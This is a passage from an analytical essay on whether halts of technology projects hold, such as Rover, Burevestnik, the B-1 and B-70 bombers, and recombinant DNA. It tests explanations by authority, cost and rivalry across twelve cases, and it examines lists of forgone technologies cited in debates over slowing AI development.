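The nuclear rocket programme lost far more. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Rover moved so quickly that many of its results, perhaps most, appeared only in informal progress reports. The material stayed secret until the programme ended, when officials declassified it wholesale. Much of it was then destroyed along with other records. Histories such as Koenig's record the main results and the causes of the early failures, but an engineer trying to reproduce a fuel element also needs the small manufacturing details that a summary leaves out.

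The old way of testing was no longer an option either. Rover's reactors released their exhaust directly into the Nevada air, but a modern programme would have to capture and clean its exhaust, which requires an expensive new facility.

The government still tried several times to revive nuclear propulsion. A secret military project called Timberwind began work in 1987 on a nuclear rocket for missile defence and had ended by 1994. In 2003 NASA started Project Prometheus, which was to send a reactor-powered craft to Jupiter's moons, but dropped the mission two years later when it needed the money for other plans.

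The most serious recent attempt to fly Rover's kind of engine was DRACO, the Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations ("cislunar" means between the Earth and the Moon). DARPA began it in 2020. NASA joined in January 2023, when its administrator hoped to fly the engine as soon as 2027, according to The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power*. NASA committed up to $300 million.

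DARPA (2023) described DRACO as building on NERVA but with a new fuel. NERVA had used weapons-grade uranium, whereas DRACO was to use uranium enriched to 5 to 20 percent, which is easier to handle under modern security rules. A different fuel requires a different reactor core, so even a complete NERVA archive would not have given the engineers a core design they could copy.

DARPA gave up on DRACO, its nuclear propulsion project, in 2025. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, gave the reasons in a talk reported in Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025). He said SpaceX had made launches much cheaper since 2020, so a spacecraft could carry more ordinary propellant, and a more efficient engine would take a long time to earn back its "massive" development cost. McHenry was partly counting on SpaceX's giant Starship, which did not yet work. Six of its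 nine test flights had ended in explosions.

DRACO ended for much the same reason that NERVA had lost its last proposed use to chemical rockets. The gap of nearly fifty years surely made DRACO more expensive, but McHenry did not blame lost data or missing skills for its end. The 1973 cancellation has survived a serious attempt at a restart mainly because chemical rockets kept improving. Nuclear Engineering International's *NASA tests nuclear space tech* reported that companies went on testing nuclear fuel with NASA after DRACO ended.

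McHenry also thought that nuclear electric propulsion was probably the better long-term choice. A reactor generates electricity for thrusters that expel charged particles. They produce far less thrust than a nuclear thermal rocket, but the propellant lasts much longer. Machi reports in *Proposed NASA Budget Zeros Out Nuclear Thermal Propulsion Tech* that NASA's budget proposal of May 2025 would have ended work on both kinds of propulsion. Within a year, the agency had changed its mind about nuclear electric propulsion and was planning to use it to send a spacecraft called Space Reactor-1 Freedom to Mars.

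The spacecraft is due to launch in December 2028 with a 20-kilowatt power system, at an estimated cost of $2.1 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NASA announced contract actions on the nuclear power module in October 2026, and on 24 November NASA (2026) said it had completed a major review and settled key elements of the spacecraft.

The early launch date depends on hardware from another halted project. In March 2026 NASA suspended the Lunar Gateway, a planned space station in orbit around the Moon, which made the station's propulsion module, contracted for $375 million, available. Steve Sinacore of NASA has described reusing the module as the one thing that makes a 2028 launch possible, according to New Space Economy's *NASA’s Space Reactor-1 Freedom* (2026). Hardware from a halted project can evidently make a different one cheaper, even when nobody wants to revive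 the original.

### Russia's nuclear-powered missile

Pluto lost its purpose because American officials were confident that ballistic missiles would get through. Russian leaders became less sure that theirs would after the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against such missiles. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and justified it as a response to that withdrawal and to American missile defence (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*). Putin later said that Russian specialists had once told him the weapon would probably never be possible (Reuters, *Russia tested new nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile*).

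Development was slow and dangerous. Russian media date its start to 2001, according to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026). By 2019 the missile had been tested at least 13 times, and American intelligence and Western analysts considered only two of those tests even partly successful, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa test site killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Two more people, reportedly soldiers, died later, so some accounts give five deaths and others seven. Hecla and Kemp conclude that a reactor accident occurred while a crew was recovering a test missile.

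The project continued after the accident. Two years later, *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (Lewis, 2021) reported that satellite images showed preparations for another test at a renovated Arctic launch site. Russia claimed a successful nuclear-powered flight in October 2023 and a much longer one on 21 October 2025, when the missile reportedly covered 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours. According to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), the 2025 flight, if it happened as claimed, was the first by an aircraft on nuclear power. If Russia's 2023 claim is also true, however, the earlier flight was the first.

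The evidence for the 2025 flight is good but incomplete. Norwegian officials confirmed a test that lasted significantly longer than earlier ones, but gave no distance. The Russian figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, close to the 925 that Hecla and Kemp's model gives for a missile of that shape. But the model also predicts radioactive gases in the exhaust, and the Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told The Insider that he knew of no detections after the Arctic flights, though he added that the wind might explain this.

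Putin announced after the flight that testing was complete and ordered preparations for deployment. But in August 2026 the usual tracking aircraft and support ships gathered around the launch site again, and Iversen concluded that more flights were coming.

The Burevestnik's design differs from Pluto's. Hecla and Kemp almost entirely rule out a ramjet and think the missile uses a turbojet, with a compressor to push air through the reactor. They estimate that it flies below the speed of sound on about 4 megawatts, less than a hundredth of the power of the reactor that Livermore tested in 1964. The missile's designers may have drawn on Soviet work on nuclear aircraft, which did not stop completely in the 1960s, since a small experimental reactor for aircraft propulsion first ran in 1974. But nobody had flown anything like the Burevestnik before, so its early failures can't be blamed simply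 on forgotten skills.

The American cancellation of 1964 bound only the American government. No treaty or law banned nuclear-powered missiles, so nothing restrained a country that later judged the need for them differently. In the formula's terms, Russian leaders decided that S had fallen.

The missile's sponsors may have been wrong about its value. *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that Russia can strike the United States with or without such weapons. Chris Spedding, a technology risk researcher, told Scientific American for *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025) that ordinary air defences could shoot down such a slow missile once they had found it, and called it "a very expensive toy." These doubts did not affect the restart, which needed only a sponsor who believed in the missile and could pay for it.

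### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that it is largely wrong to think, as many people do, that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. The physics is in textbooks, but building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge (the kind needed to ride a bicycle), which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. If designers die without training successors, that knowledge is lost, and a later generation would have to reinvent the weapon.

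MacKenzie and Spinardi's longer account, a chapter in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories and on the history of the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later his laboratory at Los Alamos had some 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical difficulties that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken.

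The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 suggests that designers' judgement can begin to fade quickly. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that, without explosions to check against, people came to trust their computer programs too much, especially as senior colleagues left. One remembered them starting to "lose touch with reality." After the moratorium, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their warheads. Losing that judgement completely would take much longer, and MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest a gap of perhaps two generations.

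MacKenzie and Spinardi list three reservations about their own argument. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible. They could learn relevant skills in other fields, such as civil nuclear power. And they might find a crude design that needs less skill than any known programme has used.

The evidence also has problems. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, so its four years don't measure the difficulty of design alone. The Livermore case in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* seems cleaner, but it is also hard to interpret. The laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to all of Los Alamos's documents, yet its first two test devices failed. Its designers were deliberately trying unfamiliar materials and techniques, which would have been risky even for experts.

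An experiment in the 1960s points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about how to design weapons to work out a credible bomb from unclassified information. They succeeded on paper, but they did not have to cast explosives or machine plutonium, where much of the tacit knowledge lies.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. That seems right given the evidence. Dennis also notes that equipment can replace skill. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only for technicians with "golden hands," but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

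### Projects stored as software

Frontier AI work leaves unusual remains because much of a model consists of files: its training code, its training data, and its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has these files can copy them perfectly for very little money. A loss like Rover's would happen only if someone deliberately deleted every copy, and a company that hoped to resume would have good reason to keep one. A finished model can also run without the people who trained it.

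Losing the people would still matter. American weapons software of the 1990s had up to a million lines of code, yet its users insisted that it did not replace human judgement. Engineers who train large AI models must also judge which odd results are harmless and which mean a costly run is going wrong, and they are unlikely to write down all they know about this. But these skills would fade slowly if the halt allowed other AI work, because people would keep practising on smaller models. A saved model that writes good code could also do some of the work of those who had left, much as the machine took over from the technicians with golden hands.

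Computers are the other likely loss. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which wear out or become obsolete, and only a few companies can make them. If a halt closed data centres and chip factories, restarting would be slow and expensive. A halt on training alone would keep both open, because the same chips also run existing models for customers. Developers would then be in much the same position as the makers of the B-1 in 1981, with working prototypes, a practised team and suppliers ready to deliver.

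## Testing authority, cost and rivalry against all the cases

The B-1 came back because a new president wanted it and its makers could still build it. Most of the other projects stayed halted. Several explanations often fit the same halt, so this section asks the same questions about every case to show which explanations have clear exceptions.

Two more American military aircraft, both described in Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, resemble the B-1, and their halts held. The B-70 was a bomber meant to fly at three times the speed of sound. In 1959 the White House told the Air Force to drop its plan for 62 of them and build only a prototype for flight tests. The F-12B was an interceptor, a fighter for shooting down bombers, based on Lockheed's SR-71 spy plane. Lockheed flew three prototypes, one of which brought down a drone from 120 miles away. The Air Force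 wanted 93 of the aircraft and Congress repeatedly voted to fund them, but Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had cancelled Pluto, refused to spend the money.

### Twelve halts on the same questions

In the table, a project has one payer if a single government funded most of the work and nobody else was ready to take over. The supersonic airliner qualifies because the government's share was at least 75 percent, and later 90 percent, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. Private profit means profit from selling the result, excluding fees on government contracts. Compliance is visible if whoever ordered the halt could tell whether people were obeying it. A restart is easy if the people, designs and equipment stayed in place. "Unclear" means the evidence supports no firm answer.

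| Project and year halted | One payer | Legal power | Substitute | Private profit | Rival thought close | Compliance visible | Easy restart | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | No | Own side only | No | No | Yes | Partly | Soviet side | No |
| B-70 bomber, 1959 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| US nuclear aircraft, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
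| Soviet nuclear aircraft, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No longer | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Nuclear ramjet, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| F-12B interceptor, mid-1960s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Until scrapped | Yes |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Yes | Over money | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes |
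| Nuclear rocket, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | No | No | Early signs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B-1 bomber, 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | No | Over money | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. The supersonic airliner could have restarted easily only for a short time, because layoffs were expected soon after the March vote. A news report in Papers Past says a Boeing executive announced that up to 5,000 might begin in about a week. The row on biological weapons covers only the American programme, because the Soviet one expanded when it should have stopped.

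### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a halt to hold if no halt holds without it. It is sufficient if every halt that has it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. They are not sufficient, since a planet could have both and no people. One counterexample refutes either kind of claim. A halt that held without a single payer shows that a single payer is not necessary, and a halt that failed with one shows that it is not sufficient.

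Few claims about politics pass such a strict test, but one that fails may still be useful. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, discusses the sociologist Theda Skocpol's argument that foreign threats help cause social revolutions. Barbara Geddes, a critic, collected data that refute the argument if it means a threat always produces a revolution, but support it if it means a threat only makes one more likely. Sekhon therefore recommends comparing how often the outcome occurs with and without the supposed cause.

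In the table, eight of the nine halts with one payer held, compared with two of the three without. The difference is in the expected direction but means very little. Suppose the two failures had fallen on the twelve cases at random. The chance that at least one would land among the three cases without a single payer is

1 − (9/12 × 8/11) ≈ 0.45

so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this favourable to the claim almost half the time.

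The columns also overlap. The nine projects with one payer also had a full substitute, and in the same nine, whoever ordered the halt could see whether people complied. These nine cases therefore can't show which of the three features mattered. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the usual way of finding a common cause with four students who arrive at the nurse's office after eating different lunches. All four had eaten coleslaw, so it is the suspect. If they had all drunk the same milk too, the comparison couldn't show whether then coleslaw or the milk was responsible.

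Lieberson argues in *Small N's and big conclusions* that to draw causal conclusions from a few cases in this way, a researcher must assume that the effect has only one cause, that the cause always produces the effect, that causes do not interact, and that there are no measurement errors. None of these assumptions is safe here. Motives are especially hard to code because much of the evidence comes from interviews and memoirs, and people tend to remember good reasons for what they did.

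The choice of cases adds another bias. Most are American, nearly all depended on government money, and people still write about them because they were controversial or involved a remarkable machine. In *Deciding to Buy*, a study of three American weapons disputes, Hodgson (2010) admits that "the richest case studies often result from the greatest conflicts." A company that quietly drops a product may leave no record for historians.

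### Is a single authority enough?

The F-12B is the best support for this claim. McNamara resisted Congress for three years, and late in 1966 he proposed breaking up the tooling for the SR-71, much of which the interceptor would have needed. Kelly Johnson, the aircraft's designer, protested that the chance of building a truly advanced interceptor from it would be "gone forever." By early 1970 workers had cut up the large jigs, and the scrap sold for seven and a half cents a pound. One official had stopped the project against the wishes of its users and Congress, and made it very expensive to restart. McNamara had more freedom than a later secretary would, because Congress had not yet passed the Impoundment Control Act, which requires officials to spend the money Congress appropriates.

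The B-1 is the strongest counterexample. Carter had the same kind of authority as McNamara and used it to cancel the bomber, but Reagan inherited that authority and revived the program. The biologists' moratorium also shows that a halt can hold without a single authority. The cases still support a narrower claim, that a single authority can stop work quickly and that the work stays stopped as long as each new holder of the office agrees with the halt or finds a restart too expensive.

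### Two bombers compared

The B-70 and the B-1 are similar cases with different outcomes. They suit the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every way except the outcome and one possible cause.

In both bomber cases, the federal government was the only payer and the White House cancelled production because it preferred missiles. The Air Force and its supporters in Congress objected, and work on prototypes continued. None of these shared facts can explain by itself why one cancellation held and the other didn't.

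The B-70 and B-1 cases differed in three ways. Kennedy confirmed the B-70 decision soon after taking office, whereas Reagan had campaigned against Carter's decision on the B-1. The case for the B-70 had also weakened in 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 at about 70,000 feet, the altitude at which the B-70 was to fly. The B-1 was designed to fly low, which the Air Force had come to see as the way to get past such missiles. Finally, three B-1s were already flying when Carter cancelled the program, but no B-70 had flown before the decision to halt it.

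Mill's method of difference requires two cases that differ in only one relevant way, and these still differ in three. One difference is flying prototypes, which are not enough to bring a project back, since the F-12B had three and stayed cancelled, although McNamara's destruction of the tooling makes this a poor test. The other two differences are hard to separate, because the loss of the U-2 gave Kennedy a good reason to agree with Eisenhower. Most likely, the B-1 returned because the next president, Reagan, believed in it, and its prototypes and test team made it cheaper for him to act on that belief. This comparison does not establish whether he would have started again from nothing.

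### Does cost do the real work?

The nuclear rocket supports this claim because it ended when the next stage was expensive and the mission that might have justified it was gone. The biological weapons programme is the strongest counterexample. It had just begun to deliver what the government had paid for over 25 years, and Nixon gave it up for other reasons. High remaining cost is therefore not necessary for a lasting halt. The supersonic airliner shows that it isn't sufficient either, since the Senate approved the aircraft's funds by 58 votes to 22 as late as 1969.

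McNicol, Burns and Wu (2015) tested a related idea on a much larger sample in *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process and Funding*. They studied 278 major American weapons programmes that entered full development between 1970 and 2007, of which the government had cancelled 53 by 2012. Of the 50 programmes whose unit cost was known to have grown by at least half, 40 survived, although many people in the defence world assume that rising costs are the main cause of cancellation. The cancellation rate for these 50 was 20 percent, compared with about 12 percent for programmes with less growth.

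McNicol and colleagues could estimate cost growth for only 25 of the 53 cancelled programmes. But even if costs had grown by 50% or more in all of the other 28, slightly over half of the programmes with that much growth would still have avoided cancellation.

The overall defence budget mattered more. By their count, 33 cancellations (about 2.8 a year) came in the twelve years when funding was falling sharply, and only 20 (about 0.6 a year) came in the other 31 years. A follow-up study, McNicol (2017), again found that cancellations were concentrated in two periods of declining procurement funds.

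These results fit the idea of remaining cost if the formula used for Pluto gains one more term. That formula treated a dollar as equally valuable in every year. When budgets shrink, each dollar spent on one project displaces something more important. Let k be the value of what a dollar would otherwise buy. Finishing makes sense if

V − S > kR

A missile that adds $600 million of value and costs another $500 million is worth finishing when k is 1. If budget cuts raise k to 1.5, the right-hand side rises to $750 million and the government should stop, although nothing about the missile has changed. Kennedy's cancellation of the nuclear aircraft may be an example. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* says the aircraft's supporters thought they were close to significant progress, but Kennedy had other plans for defence, and years of budget cuts had weakened the country's conventional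 forces.

The fear that stopping will cost more than finishing has less support. In 2008 GAO examined eight large weapons contracts that the Defense Department had ended since 1995, and none cost more to end than to complete. A narrower claim remains, that a high remaining cost puts a project at risk, especially when other projects are competing for a shrinking budget. McNicol and colleagues did not examine whether cancelled programmes stayed cancelled, and their list includes the original B-1, which was later revived.

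### Does rivalry prevent halts?

The table includes only halts, so it leaves out any project that rivalry kept going throughout. It does include cases where rivalry delayed a halt or ended one. Alarm about Soviet progress helped the nuclear-powered bomber survive an attempt to cancel it in 1958, and the test moratorium collapsed when one rival saw an advantage in resuming.

The supersonic airliner is the strongest evidence that rivalry doesn't always prevent a halt, because Congress stopped the American project when both foreign competitors were already flying. Some Americans had doubted the race from the start. Eugene Black, a former head of the World Bank, and the investment banker Stanley de J. Osborne advised the government against rushing to beat Concorde, noting that Britain had been first with a jet airliner, the Comet, and had to redesign it after three broke up in flight. Senator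 J. William Fulbright denied that American prestige would suffer if another country built "a bigger—and more expensive—mousetrap." Rivalry threatens a halt most when coming second would do real harm, as American leaders believed in 1961.

Nuclear weapons provide a harder test, because a state that gives them up may face an enemy that has them. More than thirty states have begun nuclear weapons programmes and ten have acquired the bomb, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023). Among the reasons it gives for the difference are alliances with nuclear-armed states, American pressure and norms against the weapons. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, gives the United States most of the credit, for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint. An ally's protection can evidently make it safer to stop while a rival continues. But the Academy also lists the difficulty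 of managing such a project, so some states may have failed to build a bomb rather than chosen to stop.

*(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (Mattiacci and Jones, 2016) models how states begin and abandon nuclear weapons programmes. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, states with more of the necessary technology are more likely to seek and acquire a bomb, but also more likely to give up a programme, because they could restart it at lower cost. This complicates the lesson of the B-1, because an easy restart makes a halt easier to accept as well as easier to reverse. The biologists could agree to wait partly because they would lose little, whereas McNamara could make his decision harder to reverse only by destroying something his opponents valued.

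### Were the technologies unwanted anyway?

Pluto fits this claim well, since the Defense Department never issued a requirement for it. The F-12B fits poorly, because its prototypes worked, the Air Force wanted a fleet and Congress was willing to pay for it. It could still be called "unwanted" because McNamara, who had the power to stop it, didn't want it. But by that definition every halted project was unwanted, so the claim couldn't explain any of the halts. A fairer test is whether the intended users were asking for the machine before the decision. By that test the Air Force wanted both the B-70 and the F-12B, and both halts lasted.

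Figures from McNicol and colleagues support the same conclusion. The armed services, the intended users, formally initiated 34 percent of the 53 cancellations. The defense secretary's office initiated 43 percent, and Congress and the White House initiated the rest. The services' share may be misleading, because a service sometimes cancels a programme it expects to lose anyway, to keep control of the money. Even taken at face value, that share means someone other than the intended users initiated about two-thirds of the cancellations.

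Perhaps more surprisingly, a third began with the user. In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, DeLeon (1977) gave six reasons why government programmes last so long, and argued that agencies need incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the bad ones. Kennedy set conditions for stopping the supersonic airliner, but the officials who judged them had no incentive to rule against the project.

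The cases leave open a narrower version of the claim, that a halt lasts only when no private investor expects to profit from the technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises a similar doubt about its own cases, in which society gave up enormous benefits but it was unclear who could have captured them. Among the cancellations, the supersonic airliner comes closest to a test. Its programme manager, William Magruder, promised that the government would recover its investment by the 300th aircraft and make a billion dollars by the 500th. Senator William Proxmire replied that if the prospects were so good, Boeing should go to the banks. No bank took over the project. Recombinant DNA did attract eager investors, but Boyer co-founded Genentech only after the moratorium had ended. None of the twelve cases therefore shows whether a halt can last when investors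 are eager to continue.

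## Lists of forgone technologies and what they can prove

Writers on AI have turned to lists of forgone technologies for harder tests than these twelve halts. A forgone technology is one that someone had strong reason to pursue but abandoned or never pursued. Some of those listed are worth far more than a nuclear ramjet, and people cite them as evidence that the world could also hold back on AI. The lists show that valuable technologies sometimes go unused, but not how often, because nobody who made one also counted the technologies that went ahead.

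### Where the lists come from

The list in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay has the widest range. It includes long delays, such as Japan's 250-year ban on firearms and the centuries England went without mechanised sawmills because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. It also includes projects that governments dropped or never started, such as a Soviet forerunner of the internet and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. Maas accepts almost any reason for holding back, including cost and bureaucratic infighting.

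*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) used a narrower rule. It listed technologies that seemed to have substantial economic value but were advancing "drastically slower" than they could because of concerns about safety or ethics. One entry is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Katja Grace, who also wrote the Asilomar case study, described the economic values as guesses and credited Maas's work and the language model GPT-3 with some of the inspiration.

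AI Impacts has the strictest rule, because its "resisted technological temptations" must involve concern for harm to others. The group looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to investigate. Its collection, last updated in October 2023, contains three finished case studies and eleven uninvestigated "plausible cases", including airships and dietary restrictions.

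In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) asked whether protesters had ever helped stop a technology with commercial or strategic backing like AI's. After a few hours of research on each case, Harrison estimated how much the protests had raised the probability of the outcome. The estimates include 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and 10 to 30 points for Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power. Harrison acknowledges that these are personal judgements.

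The lists are not independent. Grace drew on Maas, AI Impacts published Grace's essay, and Harrison thanks Maas for comments. Geoengineering and nuclear power each appear on several lists partly because the people making the lists had read each other's work.

### Three temptations in detail

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts researched all three completed cases. The table gives the estimates in the group's collection.

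| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local opposition |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for Covid-19 alone | Research ethics boards |

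AI Impacts' geoengineering study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), concerns spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, at a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Scientists long avoided writing about the idea, publishing one or two papers a year until 2006, when Crutzen, the editor of a climate journal, broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained much harder to arrange. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so funding was scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Two attempts to run experiments after 2010 failed.

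Without experiments, no government can be confident that the technology is safe, and large countries have been unwilling to use it without that confidence. The trillions in the table are therefore hard to interpret, because governments have declined an untested technology rather than a known benefit. Opposition has since moved into American state legislatures, many of which introduced bills from 2024 to 2026 to prohibit or strictly regulate outdoor research and use, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

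Heninger's study of nuclear power has a firmer basis, because countries that rejected nuclear power can be compared with France, which gets 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts attributes this to increasingly strict safety rules, some of which changed during construction.

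To estimate what the country gave up, Heninger supposed that nuclear plants took over 20 percent of American electricity generation from coal, and that under different rules their power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour. The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so the direct saving would be

0.20 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. But these results depend heavily on the assumption that nuclear power would replace coal. Coal supplied only about 20 percent of American electricity by 2022, so the calculation amounts to replacing all of it. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be marginal and cleaner air would prevent only about 2,000 early deaths a year.

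The third case is the weakest. In a challenge trial, researchers infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine without waiting for people to catch the disease. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, wrote that regulators rejected such trials for Covid-19 in 2020 because they thought the ethical problems were too great. The estimate in the table assumes that the trials would have brought vaccines much sooner.

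*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck 2022) gives good reason to doubt that. Experts thought a challenge trial would take anywhere from a few months to more than a year to set up. Meanwhile, the American government spent over $18 billion on vaccine testing and manufacturing, and ordinary large trials began in July 2020 and produced results by November. The companies therefore gave up little by taking this faster route. Preparing challenge trials might still have been a sensible precaution, since nobody knew in the spring of 2020 that the first vaccines would work so well.

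In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a summary for AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) put the loss from Covid-19 more cautiously, at "many thousands of lives." Korzekwa's main lesson is that social norms, especially when regulation backs them, can outweigh large incentives. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would probably have lost its standing in medicine as well as its chance of approval. Regulators also have a reason to refuse, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

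Scientists seem to have the most influence before an industry forms around a technology. Crutzen's part in the geoengineering debate suggests that one prestigious scientist can weaken a norm as well as uphold it. Limiting the use of a technology also slows its development, since builders usually learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them. These lessons are plausible, but they come from three cases that AI Impacts chose because they looked promising, and Korzekwa admits to writing more confidently than the evidence warrants.

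### From "not inevitable" to "feasible"

People who use the lists to argue for slowing AI usually reason in three steps:

1. People have forgone valuable technologies.
2. So the pursuit of a valuable technology is not inevitable.
3. So slowing AI is feasible.

The lists establish the first step, even if many entries turn out to be mistakes. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987. A later government that wanted to bring nuclear power back estimated that the decision had cost more than €50 billion. In 2011, 94 percent of voters rejected that government's plan for new plants.

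One such case is enough to refute the claim that every country pursues every valuable technology. It doesn't refute the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which Grace quotes. The conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. It has no deadline, so a fifty-year delay is consistent with it.

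The third step follows from the second only if AI resembles the forgone technologies in the ways that mattered, or if restraint is common enough that we should expect it for AI too. One reader disputed the resemblance in a comment on Heninger's essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, arguing that the economic benefits of AI are far easier to realise than those of nuclear power.

Grace and Maas are careful about this step. Grace concludes only that there are no good grounds for dismissing the idea of slowing AI, and Maas says that the history offers no reliable blueprint. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that calls for a ban on advanced AI, makes a stronger claim: "Humanity absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress." That is true of two of its examples, nuclear power and hairdressing. But a government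 can regulate hairdressing heavily without worrying about what hairdressers in other countries do.

### Entries that prove less than they seem to

Some technologies on the lists were bad business. Morrison (2025) describes the electric cabs that ran in London in the 1890s. Their operators scrapped them within two years, but this took little restraint because the cabs were expensive, broke down often and were slower than horses. Maas gives a different reason for the decline of electric cars in the United States, where buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, but a change in taste isn't restraint either.

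However, a poor business case can also result from restraint. American nuclear plants are now too expensive to compete in many places, partly because of rules that critics demanded. For each entry, someone has to check whether the technology was already uneconomic before anyone objected to it.

The reasons for stopping need checking too. Maas lists nuclear ramjet missiles among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. But no treaty banned the ramjet project, Pluto, and the arrival of ballistic missiles explains its cancellation better than its dangers do. The reason for stopping SPICE, a British project and one of the two failed geoengineering experiments, is also complicated. More than 50 organisations signed a letter against it, but Harrison notes that its principal scientist blamed a conflict of interest, because several of the engineers had applied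 for a patent.

Many entries on these lists are delays. Electric cabs returned to London in 2019, after 122 years. Nuclear power may also be recovering, because data centre demand is improving the economic case for small reactors, according to the commentary *The axis of US decline*. Human challenge trials never stopped. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, and Mann describes a more recent one in *Human Challenge Trial of a Nucleoside-Modified Messenger Ribonucleic Acid Influenza Vaccine*. Grace even counts the time Covid-19 vaccines spent in trials, which was less than a year.

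Grace wants to show that people can slow a technology down. A delay is good evidence for that, but poor evidence that a permanent ban would hold.

With geoengineering, it is unclear who could have captured the benefits. Heninger puts the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the gain to the world. A coastal city could protect itself at least as cheaply with dikes, and an oil company would gain little and might lose customers. Korzekwa considers the difficulty of capturing benefits the biggest reason to doubt the three cases. One reply is that some of the gains had obvious beneficiaries. Cheaper electricity, for example, would have saved American users billions, and governments exist partly to pursue benefits that no company can collect.

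Finally, a country can forgo a technology while the rest of the world goes on using it. Europe grows only 0.05 percent of the world's genetically modified crops. Most states that began nuclear weapons programmes never built a bomb, but other states did. Grace gives a better example of worldwide restraint, the genetic modification of humans, which countries with very different cultures have barely pursued, without any explicit agreement. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there imprisoned him. But modifying humans safely is difficult, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint was a choice.

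### Counting what went ahead

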